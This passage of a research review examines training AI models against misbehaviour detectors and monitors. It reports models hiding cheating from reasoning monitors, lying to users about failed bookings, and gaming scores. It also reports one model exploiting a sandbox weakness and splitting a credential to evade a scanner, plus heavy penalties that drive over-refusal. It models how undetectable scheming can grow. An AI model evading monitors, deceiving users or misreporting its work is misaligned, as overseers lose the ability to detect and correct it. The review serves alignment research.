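More recent work has replaced the human judges with automated tests and checked the results much more broadly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception, sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing. The agents were based on Claude Opus 4.8, and the search for each fix ran as follows:

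1. The researchers chose a small open model that clearly showed the problem, along with three to five benchmarks that measured it.
2. Each of five agents proposed a training method and wrote its own training data. Training took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
3. A separate program scored the trained model. The agents saw the scores but none of the test questions, and a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero.
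4. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, so about three-quarters of their methods used responses from the model they were training. In one method for reducing sycophancy, the model answers a question and a simulated user objects. DPO then trains the model to prefer its first answer to the one it gives when it backs down. The rejected answer is the model's own failure, and no human judges it.

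This experiment differs from targeted feedback in two ways. The agents learnt which benchmarks still needed work, but not which individual outputs had failed, and no careful reviewer checked the examples. The experiment provides more evidence about what training can do once a failure is well understood than about finding or judging failures.

The fixes passed most of the tests of generalisation. For all ten problems, the model trained with the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers then chose one leading method for each problem, and it still worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. They also used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents a scenario, talks to the model for several turns and has a judge rate its worst behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on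 almost every problem and length of conversation. The researchers had not used Petri to choose the methods, which makes this a demanding test.

For deception, the audit was less encouraging than the benchmarks. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The next table shows average audit ratings, from 1 (safest) to 10 (worst), for four methods for each of two problems, based on 100 audits per method.

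| Method's rank on the benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Bottom tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The best method for prompt injection moved the model about 86% of the way to a perfect audit rating, but the best one for deception moved it only about 28%. A model that has nearly stopped lying on benchmarks can evidently still deceive people in other situations. The lowest-ranked deception method slightly improved results on every benchmark, yet the resulting model was more deceptive in the audit than the untrained model, so a small gain on the tests used to guide training is not enough to show that a model is safer.

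#### One benchmark was not enough

Testing on a broad set of benchmarks seems to have been essential. When a team worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two others that the full search would have used, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

Chen and colleagues repeated this with jailbreaks on a larger scale. They used three teams of eight agents, and each team worked with a different benchmark. All three teams found methods that improved results on their own benchmark. A typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap. Each team's winning method made almost no difference on average on three benchmarks that the team had not used.

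A developer who selects training methods by a single detector's flag rate may run into the same problem. Flags would become rarer while the underlying failure stayed much the same, even if the model didn't try to hide it. Using several detectors that look at different forms of the failure should reduce this risk, but only if they don't all miss the same cases.

#### What else the training changed

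Each method had to pass tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, but the tests were too small to detect moderate damage. A model would usually fail only if its score fell by more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten chosen methods, and mathematics scores did so for seven, though one mathematics score fell by 10 points.

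Instruction-following got worse with all ten methods, and with five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within its margin of error, but if training had no effect and the results were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand. The true chance is higher because the results shared test questions and some starting models, but the training probably did make instruction-following worse.

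Fixing one problem could also make another worse. To test this, Chen and colleagues had agents work on ten kinds of harm at once in two models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The average audit rating improved from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger, and both improved on all ten harms. Many of the agents' attempts involved small trade-offs. In 40% of attempts on the smaller model, it became somewhat more willing to help with harmful tasks, though large losses were rare. Most of the rejected attempts had made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

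The researchers also looked for cheating by the agents and found it in 39 of 1,601 methods. Usually an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of these methods was chosen. But picking the best of roughly 150 noisy results for each problem still exaggerates the benchmark gains, which is another reason to give more weight to the held-out tests.

#### How little data can be enough

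In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model much closer to a commercial product. This version had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models. The best dataset from more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours contained around 2,400 examples, whereas published training recipes for open models have used hundreds of thousands of human comparisons or more. Training on this dataset brought the model's alignment score on the Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version.

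The result suggests that a few thousand well-chosen examples can help a great deal when the developer already knows what to fix. But the comparison favors the small dataset, because Sonnet had used the audit scores to improve that dataset, and the audit covered only ten kinds of failure, while Anthropic's full training has to address many others. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether any of their fixes would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model might well undergo.

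### From conversations to actions

A model that uses tools can do harm without writing anything offensive, so safety training on conversations may miss its worst failures. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported evidence of this in 2025. They applied ordinary safety training, with chat-style prompts, to a model that had become misaligned after learning to cheat in reinforcement learning. The model then behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, where it had to take actions. More varied safety training was an effective remedy.

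Chen and colleagues' results on prompt injection are more hopeful. The agents developed their methods using text-based benchmarks, but the best method still beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that involved using tools. This was a single problem in a model with 2 billion parameters, and resisting hidden instructions may transfer more easily than a general disposition to behave well. Developers can't assume either result will hold for their own model without testing how that model acts.

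Developers have started to use failures from agentic work in training, but they have reported little about how much it helps. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI gives examples from internal use of its long-running model. The model was told to post some results only to Slack, but it followed a benchmark's conflicting instructions to publish them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to prevent this. On another task, a scanner blocked a login credential, so the model split it into two pieces and reassembled it later.

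OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from such incidents. It introduced the training on instructions mentioned earlier after finding that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions. This training addressed a cause identified from the failures rather than particular actions, so it could in principle prevent other failures with the same cause. OpenAI says that improvements on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in use, but it gives no before-and-after rates.

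OpenAI also recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved. With the new safeguards, the company caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and judged all those it missed to be of low severity. This mainly tested the new monitoring system, and it doesn't show how often the retrained model would have misbehaved without that system. OpenAI had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored limited access. That is encouraging, but OpenAI introduced better training, closer monitoring and greater user control together, so this result doesn't show how much the training contributed.

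Anthropic's alignment assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents has a similar limitation. It reports that biased reasoning, one of the problems it investigated, has become less common in successive production models. Anthropic suspects changes to its reinforcement learning and alignment training are responsible and offers some supporting evidence, but it found no single root cause. Successive models usually differ in many ways, so the trend alone can't show which change helped.

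According to the assessment, testing before release had also given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise that the model cannot solve without exceeding its permitted scope. At both companies, real incidents revealed failures that existing tests had missed. That is a strong argument for collecting and studying flagged outputs, whether or not training on them is the best response.

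### Comparisons at equal cost

In the Sparrow study, participants in 538 conversations tried to make the original chatbot break a specific rule. In another 540, they tried to make it do anything harmful, with the specific rules listed as examples. Those given a specific rule were more likely to get the chatbot to break it, particularly if it was a rule they might not have thought of, such as the one on financial advice. Raters also agreed more about specific rules (0.53) than about harm in general (0.37), on a scale that, like kappa, corrects for chance.

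Glaese and colleagues then trained two classifiers on the same labelled conversations. One predicted whether each rule had been broken, while the other predicted only whether any rule had been broken. The first ranked a random violation above a random harmless conversation 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the second. Even with half the data, the rule-by-rule classifier reached 81%.

These results favour precise questions about known failures, but both groups of participants were looking for failures, and the comparison covered only the classifier. The broad instruction also revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered, in about 3% of the conversations it produced. A developer who targeted only known problems might have missed them.

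Xu and colleagues' classifiers allow a rougher comparison between choosing training data carefully and using more of it. They were scored out of 100 on the adversarial conversations, using a measure that combines precision and the true positive rate. The basic classifier scored 61.0, and a larger one trained with much more automatically labelled text scored only 61.5. Adding the adversarial conversations to the larger classifier's original training data raised its score from 60.7 to 80.8. It did no better than before on older tests, so the new conversations helped mainly on tests that resembled them.

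Two studies from earlier sections compared selected and random data more directly. Selection helped a great deal in *RLTHF*, which trained a reward model, but little or not at all in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, which trained language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* is more relevant here because it measured the language models' behaviour, though neither study selected outputs that a detector had flagged as harmful.

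*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) tested an automated agent that fine-tunes a model to correct reported safety failures. The agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak more than baselines that do not adapt. This gives some support for adjusting training to the reported failures, but the comparison tested the agent's whole approach and did not separately test the choice of which outputs to review.

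Chen and colleagues' study suggests that a developer with excellent feedback on the right failures could still lose much of its benefit by using the wrong training method. In one experiment on sycophancy, agents could build any training data they liked, including from the model's own responses, but had to use ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Their best method closed only 4.5% of the gap. With the same computing budget, allowing them to add a training term similar to the KL penalty raised this to 18.7%, and allowing any training method raised it to 26.4%. However, each condition was run only once, on a small model, and the Opus experiment achieved much more by changing only the data.

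The same study includes a human proposal much like targeted feedback. For deception, one researcher suggested asking the model each question under pressure two or three times, using a simple rule to detect false statements, and training mostly on the questions where it gave in. The best automated method did not select questions this way. In Anthropic's summary, human ideas for deception closed 20% of the gap, far less than the automated methods. This is weak evidence about the value of targeting because the methods differed in other respects, and the human researchers had one attempt while the agents could learn from their own results.

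Sparrow's fall to 8%, BlenderBot's retraining and the ten automated fixes all show that additional safety training can make a model safer. They don't show that the same amount of feedback on a broader sample would have achieved less. A fair comparison would have to count the time spent finding each failure as well as the number of labels, because each of Xu and colleagues' adversarial conversations ran to 14 turns, while a reviewer can judge an ordinary output in far less time.

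## Does the model learn to behave well or to avoid the flag?

Training against a detector penalizes flagged outputs. A model can avoid the penalty by misbehaving less, or by misbehaving in ways the detector misses. Suppose misbehaviour earns the model an extra reward *g*, the detector flags it with probability *t*, and each flag reduces the reward by *p*. On average, misbehaving earns *g* − *tp* more reward than behaving well, so the model gains from it whenever *g* is greater than *tp*.

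Suppose a coding model gains 2 points by cheating on a test, and a detector flags half of its cheating (*t* = 0.5). With a penalty of 3, the model still gains an average of 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 points by cheating. With a penalty of 10, it loses an average of 3 points. A larger penalty can therefore make up for a mediocre detector, but only if *t* stays the same, and each way of cheating has its own *t*. The table gives the average net gain from three versions of the same cheat.

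| Penalty | Detector flags 50% | Detector flags 5% | Detector flags 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.5 | +1.85 | +1.97 |
| 10 | −3 | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| 100 | −48 | −3 | +1 |
| 1,000 | −498 | −48 | −8 |

A penalty of 10 makes the most obvious version unprofitable but barely affects the other two. The break-even flag rate is *g*/*p*, so multiplying the penalty by ten only cuts that rate to a tenth, and any version flagged less often than that is still profitable.

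The bottom row looks safe only because it ignores false alarms. If the detector also flags harmless answers with probability *f*, behaving well loses *fp* on average, and misbehaviour scores higher whenever *g* > (*t* − *f*)*p*. With a false positive rate of 1% and a penalty of 1,000, a harmless answer loses 10 points on average and the least detectable cheat loses 8, so the cheat is 2 points ahead. If the detector can't tell some version of the misbehaviour from ordinary answers, no penalty is large enough to deter it. A refusal that never triggers the detector would score higher than both, which is one way heavy penalties lead to over-refusal.

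Developers may also start with too high an estimate of *t*. In Karne's study, the linear probe caught refused requests about three times as often as answered ones. If the same gap held for outputs, a developer who set the penalty using the higher rate would make it about three times too small for answered requests, which are the cases that matter.

None of this requires a model that wants to deceive anyone, since an undetected cheat is simply a high-scoring answer.

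### What a KL penalty adds

The model also has to find the undetected version, and a KL penalty makes that harder. The DPO formula given earlier makes each answer's probability under the ideal model proportional to its original probability times exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the reward and a larger β means a heavier KL penalty.

Suppose the coding model originally behaves well in about half its answers and cheats openly in about half, and one answer in a million is the cheat that the detector flags 5% of the time. The penalty for a flag is 10, and there are no false alarms. Relative to behaving well, open cheating then has a reward of −3 and the rare cheat has a reward of 1.5. With β = 0.1, the ideal model gives the rare cheat 87% of the time. With β = 0.2, it gives the rare cheat 0.4% of the time and almost always behaves well. Open cheating disappears in both cases, so the detector's flag rate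 would drop sharply either way.

This protection depends on the original model rarely producing the undetected cheat. If it did so in 1% of answers, a model trained with the heavier KL penalty would still end up cheating in 97% of them.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) cites two earlier studies as evidence that training against a detector can produce evasion instead of better behaviour, depending on the detector's quality, the training algorithm and the regularisation (such as a KL penalty). In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues used deception probes to penalise the reward. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave found that weakening the KL penalty clearly increased deception when the lie detector caught around 70% of lies, but mattered much less when the detector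 caught around 90%.

### Removing flagged answers from training

A cautious developer might drop flagged outputs from the training data instead of penalising them. By the same arithmetic, a flagged answer then gets no reward and an unflagged one still gets *g*, so the average reward for misbehaviour is (1 − *t*)*g*, which is above zero unless the detector catches everything. Filtering reduces the reward for misbehaving but can't make it negative, and it still favours the kinds of misbehaviour that the filter catches least.

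Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested filtering when *g* was large. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users, some of whom gave high marks to harmful answers. In a therapy setting, for example, users wanted encouragement for drinking, theft or violence. In a booking setting, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when told about it.

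Before training, the model behaved well except in some of its advice on risky choices. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging harmful habits and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. It also learnt subtler ways to keep ratings up, such as questioning whether a user's trip was a good idea.

Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini check every conversation before training and tried four ways of using its verdicts:

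- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour, with flagged conversations discarded;
- the same, but with a list of principles in the instruction;
- a harm rating from 1 to 5, with everything above 2 discarded;
- the general instruction again, but with flagged conversations kept as examples of what not to do.

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four was clearly the best. The fourth is closest to targeted feedback, since it trains against the flagged output instead of ignoring it. Combining it with the 1-to-5 rating brought no benefit. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model discouraged users from booking instead, which is less blatant than a lie and harder for a detector or a reviewer to recognise.

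The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. GPT-4o-mini often failed to recognise the harm in bookings and in advice about risky choices. It recognised most of the harm in the therapy and politics settings, but the model being trained still learnt to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained. Current models are much better judges than GPT-4o-mini, which should help with the first problem. A better judge would help less with the second, because each remaining conversation looked acceptable on its own.

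Two other results bear on how a developer could detect the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the model learnt to identify them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Making general safety data up to 75% of the training mix did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers may need to inspect flagged outputs from the actual training conversations. The users were simulated, and the booking tool failed far more often than a real one would, so the study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how common they are.

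### Training against probes

Some researchers think a developer should never train on a detector that reads the model's internal workings. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that doing so partly rewards concealment, as penalising outputs can. It also quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls the practice the "most forbidden technique" because it spoils the detector that would reveal the problem. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replies that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. He sees no reason in principle to permit this for outputs and forbid it for internals, and says whether to train on internals depends on facts nobody has established yet.

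*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* supplies some of those facts. Its experiments used probes as the only safety signal. For harmfulness, the researchers started with two models that readily answered harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed. They fitted the probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless stored answers. Each training step then worked as follows:

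1. The model writes new answers to a mix of harmful and harmless requests.
2. The probe reads the model's activations at every token of those answers and gives each a score *z*, which is above zero if the token looks harmful.
3. Training reduces max(0, 1 + *z*), averaged over the tokens. The loss is zero only when every token is on the harmless side by a margin of 1.
4. A KL term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary instructions.

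In one version, the researchers kept the probe frozen. In another, they updated it after every step by running the current model on the same 1,500 stored answers and refitting the probe to the new activations. They also compared a single linear probe with a set of 16 non-linear probes that flags a token if any of the 16 does. The table shows harmfulness on 40 requests not used in training, from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. A language model scored the answers from their text.

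| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Single probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Single probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Set of 16, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Set of 16, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| DPO on 750 preference pairs | 0.15 | 0.52 |

With frozen probes, the training loss fell to zero, but the answers remained harmful. With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially, and scores for knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following stayed near their original level overall. Discarding the probe and fitting a new one from scratch after each step worked about as well as updating it, so the benefit came from refitting the probe by either method. Updated probes also outperformed DPO when examples were scarce, though with 5,000 pairs DPO reached a similar trade-off between safety and usefulness on Mistral.

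The method also improved honesty. Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, avoided contradicting its stated beliefs under pressure in 47% of test cases before training and in 63% to 75% afterwards, depending on the type of probe.

#### What the models said instead

Hardly any of the improvement on harmful requests came from refusals, which made up at most 1% of answers from the best models trained with updated probes. The models often reinterpreted the request. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the retrained Llama explained that a "bomb" dish is an especially tasty one and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers appeared to comply but contained nothing usable, and many, particularly from Mistral, were broken or repetitive.

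These answers are harmless, so the models had not merely evaded the probe. But a user with a legitimate question gets no explanation and may not realise that the model has declined. Like a penalty, the probe's score doesn't specify what the model should say instead. The honesty experiment did not have this problem. Its answers stayed coherent and mostly improved by challenging a false premise or admitting something the original model had concealed.

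The new behaviour was also fragile. After the researchers fine-tuned the safest Llama model on 400 harmless conversations, its harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had conventional safety training, stayed at about 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the fine-tuning overrode a small update from the probe training. Developers routinely train models further, so an improvement that disappears this easily would be of little use unless the probe training came last.

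#### Could a new probe still read the model?

After training, the researchers fitted fresh linear probes to see whether harmfulness was still detectable. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. This chance was 85% to 90% for the models trained with updated probes, compared with 88% and 89% before training. For honesty, it was 98% to 99%, compared with 99% before training. Fresh probes also worked on the models that had evaded the frozen probes.

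This is good evidence against the strongest form of Mowshowitz's warning, that training on a probe quickly destroys the ability to monitor, but weaker evidence that a fresh probe would catch the retrained model's remaining failures. The main test used stored answers rather than ones the retrained model had written, and a probe can separate stored answers well but still miss an unusual failure in the model's own. Training was also short, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, and the study leaves open what would happen under stronger optimisation.

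### Rewards on written reasoning

A monitor can also check a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) for signs of misbehaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that when a model is penalised for what such a monitor detects, it can keep misbehaving but stop revealing this in its reasoning.

Whether that happens should depend on how the reward for the reasoning relates to the reward for the final output. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, by Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three relations. The rewards are aligned if the same reasoning earns both, as when a model gets credit for checking its work and the checking also improves its answers. They are orthogonal if earning one doesn't affect the other, which might be true of a reward for writing the reasoning in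 English. They are in conflict if the reward for the reasoning penalises the reasoning that produces the best-scoring output.

The two rewards conflict in the case of the coding model. Cheating earns 2 points, and the model plans it in its written reasoning, where the monitor penalises any sign of the plan. Both rewards can be high only if the reasoning no longer reflects what the model does. If the developer fixes the test so that cheating earns nothing, the conflict goes away, even with the same monitor and penalty. This is a good reason to look for the source of *g* before adding a penalty.

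The classification is hard to apply because training can affect reasoning that is not itself rewarded. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that penalising only the output can still make reasoning less informative. A model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise to producing safe-looking reasoning. Such reasoning also tends to come before safe outputs, so training reinforces the two together. Hiding the reasoning from the detector therefore does not fully prevent this.

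#### Restoring readable reasoning

Reasoning that has become uninformative may not have to stay that way. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a further stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the output that follows it. The model answers a prompt several times, and the method checks how probable each output is under its own reasoning and under the reasoning from the other attempts. Ignoring a correction for length, the reward is

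log [ probability under its own reasoning / average probability under all the attempts ]

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 given three other pieces of reasoning. The average is 0.3 and the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the reasoning made no difference to the output, all four probabilities would be equal and the reward would be zero.

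Training focuses on the least informative reasoning. A second term limits how much the output following a given piece of reasoning can change, which discourages the model from developing a private code. Training uses no monitor, so the model has no particular detector to evade.

Anwar and colleagues tried this on three models whose reasoning had deteriorated for different reasons. The first had learnt to reason briefly, and its reasoning had become less clear and complete. On a set of science questions, the new training recovered 56% of the lost clarity and completeness while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On a set of mathematics problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

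The other two models had learnt to hide misbehaviour. The first was a coding model trained to pass visible tests while evading a monitor of its reasoning. The second was a customer-service model that concealed product defects. It had been fine-tuned on documents about concealing defects and about a monitor that would look for such concealment, but none of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning.

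| | Coding model, before | Coding model, after | Customer-service model, before | Customer-service model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves | 86% | 27% | 56% | 25% |
| Monitor catches the misbehaviour | 1% | 37% | 40% | 93% |
| Misbehaves without being caught | 85% | 17% | 34% | 2% |

The last row multiplies the rate of misbehaviour by the share the monitor missed. For customer service, the percentages cover only cases where the product had a defect. Both models misbehaved less often, and the monitor caught a larger share of the remaining misbehaviour. For the coding model, false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The share of correct programs rose from 11% to 49%, mainly because the model's reasoning changed and led to honest solutions, not because it began to confess to the same cheats.

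The monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the coding model's remaining cheats. Anwar and colleagues also produced the problems deliberately, and they leave open whether the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger models. They did not test whether the reasoning stays readable if the developer goes back to penalising what the monitor finds. If it doesn't, the two kinds of training would undo each other.

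### When the improvement is likely to be real

In both the calculation and the experiments, real improvement is more likely when misbehaviour earns little reward and when the detector catches the versions that the model can easily reach. A KL penalty also helps if the original model seldom misbehaves undetected. A reviewer's correction should help too, for the reasons given earlier, but none of these experiments compared corrections with a penalty on the same flagged outputs.

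Developers also have to update the detector as the model changes, which is easier with a probe than with a text classifier. When the model changes, its activations on the same stored answers change too, so the developer can refit a probe without collecting new labels. A text classifier gives a stored answer the same score however the model has changed, so updating it means finding and judging new outputs, including ones it did not flag. DeepMind did something similar with Sparrow when it sent testers back to attack each improved version. Finding and judging new outputs is probably one of the best uses of a careful reviewer's time.

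The studies' results differ most on whether a monitor remains useful after a model is trained against it. Baker and colleagues found that the model's reasoning stopped being a reliable guide, while in the probe study harmfulness remained as readable as before. This may be because they trained against different things. Reasoning is text the model writes, so training can change it directly, whereas a model may need to represent harmfulness internally to handle a harmful request at all. The difference might equally come from the probe study's short training and small update. Nobody has run both experiments on the same model for the same length of time.

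The studies also differ on how much a fixed detector can achieve. Frozen probes changed behaviour only modestly, but a fixed language-model judge often reduced harm in Williams and colleagues' experiments, and Sparrow's rule classifier clearly did. A judge that reads the text may be harder to evade than a single probe. In each case the researchers could tell better behaviour from evasion only because they measured behaviour separately, with another judge, human testers or hidden tests of the code, so it matters a great deal which detectors a developer keeps out of training.

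## Which detectors should be used in training and which kept for testing?

A detector used in training is a poor test of how well the training worked. Training pushes the model towards outputs that the detector doesn't flag, so the developer should expect a clean result whether the model has improved or has learnt to avoid the flag. A detector kept out of training gives better evidence, for the same reason that machine learning researchers test models on data they didn't train them on. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* notes that a good score on such data is a strong sign that the model hasn't just found a strange solution that fits its training examples.

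In targeted feedback, a detector can lose its value as a test even if its score never enters the loss. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful outputs and the detector flags 80. Reviewers write corrections for those 80, and training eliminates those kinds of failure but leaves the other 20 untouched. Correct flags fall from 80 to zero, while harmful outputs fall only from 100 to 20. The model hasn't learned to evade the detector, but the detector can't show what training missed because it was used to select the outputs for correction.

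### Discarding a model or training it to pass

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, Matt MacDermott compares two ways of using a test on whole models. In his example, a developer has a list of training ideas, and a model trained with a random one has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning it behaves as its developers intend. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

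Suppose the developer trains 100 models, 10 of them aligned, and discards those that fail a test used only after training. If 9 of the 10 aligned models and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, half of the 18 remaining models are aligned. The test has raised the aligned share from 10% to 50%.

Now suppose the developer adds a term to the training loss that penalizes failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to evade, meaning that every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. Training would then probably make that small change and leave the model misaligned. All 100 models would pass, but still only 10 would be aligned. The 50% can be calculated from the assumptions, but the 10% is MacDermott's expectation, since nobody can be sure which way a penalty will push training.

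In his analogy, a person wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker. If she stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If she first puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, people can look up the translation, and the winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else.

Discarding models is expensive because, at these rates, the developer needs between five and six training runs for each model that passes. That is hardly practical for the largest models. Restarting from an earlier point in the same run costs less, but *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* notes that the odds of passing on the next attempt depend on how far back the developer goes and on what the failed test revealed.

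The calculation is also valid only if the training ideas succeed or fail independently. A commenter on MacDermott's post expects them to be correlated, because many ideas will work if alignment turns out to be easy and almost none will if it turns out to be hard. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does, and the test's mistakes are independent. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50%, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is aligned is only 10%, and after two failures and a pass it is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying ideas will eventually get a pass even if none of them works.

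Developers usually choose their next idea by looking at earlier test scores, so their methods become somewhat fitted to the test. MacDermott accepts this but says that overfitting to a validation set is much less of a problem in practice than overfitting to training data. However, a test that guides hundreds of attempts acts much like a training signal, and Chen and colleagues' experiments with automated researchers suggest that the overfitting can still be serious. When their agents searched for jailbreak fixes using a single benchmark, the winning methods barely helped on benchmarks the agents had not used.

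How much discarding helps also depends on the starting odds and the quality of the test. If only 1% of attempts produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott concedes that prospects would be bleak in that case. He is arguing against the belief that a developer who detects misalignment must either stop all development or train against the detector.

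### When training against a monitor increases the danger

The same reasoning can apply to scheming, which Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) describes as covertly and strategically pursuing goals the developers didn't intend. Suppose a training run produces an aligned model (with probability *A*), a schemer that the monitor detects (*W*), or a schemer that it can't detect (*S*), where *A* + *W* + *S* = 1.

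Training against the monitor removes the detectable schemers, so afterwards only the other two outcomes are left, with probabilities *A*′ and *S*′. Let *R* be the factor by which training improves the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers:

*A*′/*S*′ = *R* × *A*/*S*

Since *A*′ and *S*′ add up to 1,

*S*′ = *S*/(*S* + *RA*)

This is smaller than *S* only if *S* + *RA* is greater than 1. Replacing 1 with *A* + *W* + *S* and simplifying gives the condition

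*R* > 1 + *W*/*A*

With *A* = 0.5, *W* = 0.4 and *S* = 0.1, *R* must be above 1.8. The table shows what happens at different values.

| *R* | Aligned after training | Undetectable schemer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 83% | 17% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 94% | 6% |

In the first row, every detectable schemer has become an undetectable one, as in MacDermott's pessimistic case. In the second row, training favours neither outcome, but the chance of an undetectable schemer still rises from 10% to about 17%, because the probability of a detectable schemer moves to the other two outcomes. At the threshold of 1.8, the result is the same as if every detectable schemer had become aligned. To do better, training must also reform some of the schemers that the monitor could never have caught, which is hard when the training signal comes from that monitor.

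The condition gets harder to meet as detectable scheming becomes more common. With *A* = 0.3 and *W* = 0.6, *R* must exceed 3. If many different training runs produce detectable schemers, there are more chances for one of them to become undetectable instead of aligned, even though more examples of a failure should make training against it more effective. If all the examples come from a single run, they provide much less evidence about *W*, and their variety may help the training.

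#### Which alternative the developer has

The threshold compares training with leaving a detected schemer as it is, presumably unreleased. That is the right comparison for a developer who would otherwise stop. Another developer might otherwise discard the model and start again until the monitor found nothing. If the runs are independent, starting again gives the odds in the second row of the table, with a 17% chance of an undetectable schemer. Training against the monitor is then better than starting again if *R* is above 1 and worse if *R* is below 1. The stricter condition is more an argument for stopping than for retraining.

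The model also assumes that the monitor never flags an aligned model, that training removes every detectable schemer, and that the line between detectable and undetectable is sharp. In practice, detection depends on effort and luck, and a schemer that evades one check may fail the next. The model further assumes that the developer can only train on the incriminating examples or leave them alone, but fixing a faulty training task, or training on a principle drawn from the flag, might give a better *R* than a penalty.

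The main difficulty is that nobody can measure *R* directly, because it depends on how many schemers go undetected. A developer could estimate it by training against some monitors and checking the result with others whose mistakes seem unrelated to those of the first group. In experiments on evasion, training against strong detectors with a firm KL penalty tends to improve behaviour, while training against weak ones can teach evasion. These results give only a rough idea of what to expect, because the experiments followed particular models through training and did not measure how often a whole training run ends in a schemer.

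For most flagged outputs, the stakes are also lower than the formula implies. If an answer like o3's about igniting pyrotechnic charges slips past the detector, the result is one more harmful answer, not a model scheming against its developer. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* makes roughly the same distinction. Its author is more willing to train out careless work and reward hacking than scheming, and thinks developers should probably not deploy a model they have caught scheming.

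### Outputs, written reasoning and internals

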